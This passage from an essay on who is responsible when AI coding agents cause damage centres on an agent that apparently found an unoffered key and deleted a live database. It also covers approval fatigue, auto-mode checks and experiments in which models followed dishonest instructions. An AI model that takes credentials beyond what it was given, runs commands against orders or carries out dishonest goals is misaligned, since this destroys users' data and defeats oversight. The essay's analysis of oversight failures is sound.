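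| Railway, cloud host | Could refuse or delay any deletion | Already gave its website users 48 hours to undo one | Yes, and it made the change within days |
| PocketOS, business user | Chose the agent, the place it kept the key and its own backups | Did not know the key's powers, though Railway's documentation warned about backups | Could have kept a recent copy elsewhere |

Railway most clearly meets all three conditions. It deleted data immediately because customers' automated scripts relied on instructions taking effect at once. But it already thought that a person clicking on its website might need time to reconsider, and it was inviting AI agents to use its service. Crane notes that Railway had promoted its connection for agents the day before the accident.

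Anthropic knew about a specific kind of failure. In March 2026, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described agents that searched for other credentials after a login failed, and reported that the company had documented such overeager behaviour in Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not have known about PocketOS's key, and anyone who read that warning could have acted on it. But a small company that uses Cursor has little reason to read the model vendor's engineering blog, so Anthropic's duty to warn was mostly to make sure Cursor knew about the risk and acted on it.

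Cursor's responsibility is harder to judge without knowing which mode PocketOS used. Crane lists earlier cases, including one from December 2025. By his account, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in that case after an agent kept running commands against a user's explicit order. If PocketOS left approvals on and the agent got past them, Cursor deserves much of the blame. If PocketOS chose "Run Everything", Cursor's share depends on how it presented that choice.

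Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* blames the deletion partly on a decision to give an AI agent access to the live system. On Crane's account, nobody made that decision, because the agent found the key. Leaving a powerful key in a file that an agent can read is careless but common, and Railway's process had not warned PocketOS how powerful the key was. Relying on a three-month-old copy was worse, because PocketOS controlled that and any accident could have exposed the mistake. The deletion also disrupted Saturday for the rental businesses and their customers, although they met none of the three conditions.

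### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Makers and operators are normally responsible for a machine because they can foresee and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that its maker didn't write and its operator can't inspect. If neither can predict its behaviour, it would be unfair to blame either. Matthias thought society would have to either accept the gap or stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

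Opus 4.6 was not learning from PocketOS as it worked, but his argument still applies to the model because nobody wrote the rules that make a language model choose one action over another. No one at Anthropic or Cursor could have predicted that the agent would delete this volume, and PocketOS was even less able to. The argument does not reduce Railway's responsibility, because Railway's system did exactly what its engineers had programmed it to do.

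The other three companies could each have reduced the risk without predicting this particular deletion. Someone who lets a dog that bites loose in a park is to blame for doing so, even without knowing whom it will bite. Anthropic knew that agents sometimes took credentials nobody had offered them, and Cursor knew that agents sometimes deleted things against instructions. PocketOS at least knew that software and programmers make mistakes, which is why companies keep backups.

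Part of the gap remains, because four slightly careless companies may each deserve too little blame to match a serious loss. Product liability law can sometimes still make a company pay, but people may also want someone to condemn. The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 that this wish could lead people to condemn the wrong person after a robot causes harm.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines who that person tends to be. Elish uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated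 on operators' errors, although the design of the controls had shaped what the operators could know and do.

After the PocketOS deletion, blame moved toward the customer in much the same way. In Cooper's phrase, the AI belonged to the customer, and the customer had handed over the key. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another customer thought people would be fine as long as they didn't leave their key in a random file "like this guy did". The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as both the system's deployer and a party it harmed, which is accurate but shows how close the two roles are.

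Crane fits Elish's concept only in part. He ran the company, and he or his staff chose the agent and the backup arrangements, so he had far more control over his setup than a pilot has over a cockpit. But he had little control over the key's powers, and to that extent the forum user blamed him for Railway's design. Crane could also turn the blame back on Cursor and Railway, which most small businesses could not have done, because people viewed his post more than 6.8 million times. Railway changed its product that week.

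Anthropic and Cursor were too far from the event to be crumple zones in Elish's sense, which helped them. Both stayed out of the public argument at first, while the customer and the host explained themselves. The words "rogue" and "confessed" also put some of the blame on the agent. Elish wrote about people, but blaming the software has a similar effect, because an agent can't pay compensation or change its own permissions. In California, a defendant can no longer argue in defence that the AI acted autonomously.

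In the running example, the kitchen-equipment firm's sales clerk is a better candidate for a crumple zone. The clerk clicked "always allow" when the office assistant asked to delete an old price list. Suppose that a month later the assistant tidies the shared drive and deletes three years of customer records. The log would show the clerk's name and the time of the click. But disciplining the clerk would not change the wrapper company's decision to make permission to delete one file cover all files, or the firm's decision to let a clerk give that permission without asking anyone.

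### How people use approval

That clerk behaved much like most users of coding agents. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before every command or change to a file. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic's February study of how people used it. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users did not step in much more often to make up for it. The study itself, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets the trend as a gradual build-up of trust, and notes that part of it may come from users changing a cautious default to suit themselves.

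By the summer, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 62 per cent of users had bypassed the checks at some point or had clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that control the computer. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules allowing some of these commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Users who still received permission requests approved 97 per cent of them.

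A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. While each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent for commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent for those shown after 50 or more requests.

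Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, an automatic check that allows ordinary actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have let through, so using both would still have let through 110 dangerous commands.

These figures come from the company that sells the automatic check, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. People guarding their own customer database may read more carefully. Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions, but it looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and users may choose different modes for different work. These limitations cast less doubt on the fall in attention during a session, because that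 finding comes from comparing testers under the same conditions.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans for whole tasks, but 3 per cent of its requests to approve a single action. Plans come up less often and are easier to understand. In the PocketOS case, the request to Railway identified the volume only by a code, so even a careful reader would have seen that something was about to be deleted, but not that it was the live database.

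The legal scholar Ben Green found a similar weakness in public administration. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that require officials to oversee the algorithms their agencies use. Green concluded from research on human judgement that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, such as recognising when a system is wrong and overruling it only then. The policies can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift accountability to the overseeing official. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works.

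Green wrote about government decisions, but his last proposal also applies to approval buttons. A wrapper company that presents approval as a safeguard could test whether its customers' staff notice a bad email or a dangerous deletion. Anthropic's experiment is a test of that kind, and its result casts doubt on the approval requests that Anthropic had used as its own default.

### Delegating through a goal

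Approval settings also affect what people ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the basic task, participants reported the result of a die roll and could earn more by reporting a higher number than they rolled. Some reported the result themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways: by writing explicit rules for what to report, by choosing example data to train the machine, or by setting a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

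About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported for themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote explicit rules for the machine. When they used the dial, more than 84 per cent asked for some dishonesty. Lying was equally easy for the machine in every case, but only the people who wrote rules had to spell out the lie. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes an earlier review by Köbis and co-authors, from 2021, which stressed that an AI delegate lets people benefit from misconduct while keeping their distance from it.

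In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. They did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people. But human agents carried out 25 to 40 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, while the models carried out well over half. Adding specific prohibitions to the models' instructions reduced their compliance but usually didn't end it. The models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

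This research doesn't explain the PocketOS deletion, since nobody there asked for anything dishonest. It is more relevant to the kitchen-equipment firm's sales manager, who told the assistant to sound confident about delivery dates and let it send emails he hadn't read. He never had to write "promise a date we can't meet". He is responsible for the instruction, and more so if he preferred not to know how the assistant would carry it out. But the wrapper company chose the interface, and users will probably make more dishonest requests if they only set a goal and press "go" than if they see the sentence they are about to send.

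### Responsibility for a default

When customers never open the settings, it is reasonable to hold the wrapper company responsible for the default, as with the kitchen-equipment firm's training switch. Responsibility is harder to assign when the default was cautious and the customer changed it.

By June 2026, Anthropic knew that a large share of Claude Code users were bypassing its cautious old default or approving requests by reflex. That weakened any defense that users who bypassed the default had chosen to. A default that drives people to the most dangerous alternative protects them less than its description suggests. A company that sees this in its own data should be answerable for leaving users to choose between constant interruption and no checks.

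Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, which people with no programming experience use. Anthropic's evidence suggests that this is the better default, but the change also makes Anthropic more responsible for what auto mode's check misses, because customers who never open the settings no longer review actions. Anthropic still sensibly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its own experiment suggests that many would do so badly.

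Cursor made a similar change, according to its *Run Modes*. On 22 May, it removed the "Ask Every Time" option for new users, though they can get the same effect by leaving the list of permitted commands empty. On 29 May, "Auto-review", in which a small model checks riskier commands, became the recommended default. *Auto-review Run Mode* describes this check as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". A customer who reads that should keep important systems out of the agent's reach, but one who sees only the word "recommended" may reasonably expect more protection.

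A company takes on more responsibility when it moves customers away from a setting they chose. In June, Paul Boudreaux complained in *Run mode not respected* that Cursor had added a pre-ticked box, "Enable Auto-review", to its approval requests. Clicking "Run" without unticking the box approved the command and also changed the mode for all future ones. A Cursor representative called the box an "intentional nudge" but conceded that it was not clear enough about consent. In the spring, another user had described a pop-up that offered to approve everything from then on and was easy to mistake for an announcement. The person who asked *How can I require Cursor to ask for my approval* found that the requests had stopped and did not remember changing anything.

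None of these users suffered any reported damage. But after an accident, the log could show that each of them had turned approval off. A log that also recorded what the screen displayed and which boxes the company had ticked in advance would give a much fairer picture of who made the decision.

### Who should bear the loss

Cursor describes "Run Everything" with the words "You accept the risk and want zero prompts." There is a good argument for making the customer bear that risk. The customer benefits from the faster work, knows which data is valuable and can keep copies. Cursor can't tell whether an agent is working on a student's exercise or a hospital's records. If Cursor had to pay for every accident in this mode, it would have to remove the option or raise its prices, which would make careful customers pay for careless ones. On this argument, PocketOS should bear its own loss if it had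 turned approval off.

But people can accept only risks they understand. A programmer who chooses "Run Everything" accepts that the agent may damage the project it is working on. It is much less clear that he accepts the risk of it looking for a key in an unrelated file and using it to delete live data at another company. He also has to have made the choice himself, which is doubtful if he only failed to untick a box. And he can't accept a risk for other people. The rental businesses never agreed that PocketOS's agent could run without approval, so they could fairly ask PocketOS for compensation even if PocketOS has no good claim against anyone else.

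The main reply to Cursor's argument is that approval would have made little difference. If reviewers in general did as badly as Anthropic's testers, someone who turned approval off gave up about a one-in-seven chance of stopping a dangerous command, or about one in twenty late in a long session, and so contributed little to the loss. The same reasoning applies to someone who left approval on and clicked "yes" to the fiftieth request of the day. A vendor that knows these figures shouldn't be able to put the whole loss on the customer because of either choice.

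The reply doesn't excuse the customer for everything. Someone who approves a rare request that plainly reads "delete the live database and all its backups" had a real chance to refuse. The reply also doesn't mean the wrapper company should always pay, because even when the approval step gives the customer no real chance to refuse, several other people may have been able to prevent the loss. However badly the approval step works, customers still decide what an agent can access and whether they have a copy of their data.

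The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that accident law should often place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Railway could most cheaply have prevented the deletion from being immediate and irreversible, because it already had a 48-hour delay and only had to apply it to one more route. PocketOS could also have avoided most of the loss cheaply by keeping a recent copy with another company. It would be harder to place much of the loss on Anthropic, which could have reduced the risk only by changing the model for everyone.

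Cursor's share of the responsibility depends on the approval mode, and would be largest if Cursor had used a pop-up or a ticked box to move PocketOS to automatic approval.

The same approach gives a fairly clear answer about who should bear the loss of the kitchen-equipment firm's customer records. The wrapper company could have moved deleted files to a bin for 30 days, at little cost, and could have limited "always allow" to the folder the clerk was working in. If it did neither, it should bear most of the loss. If it did both, and the firm's manager then turned the bin off after a plain warning, the firm should bear it. The clerk should not bear the loss in either case.

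The law may not produce that result. The EU's product liability rules exclude data used for professional purposes, so the firm would depend largely on a contract that the wrapper company wrote. A customer with little bargaining power can protect itself better by keeping its own backups and giving the assistant an account that cannot delete anything important.
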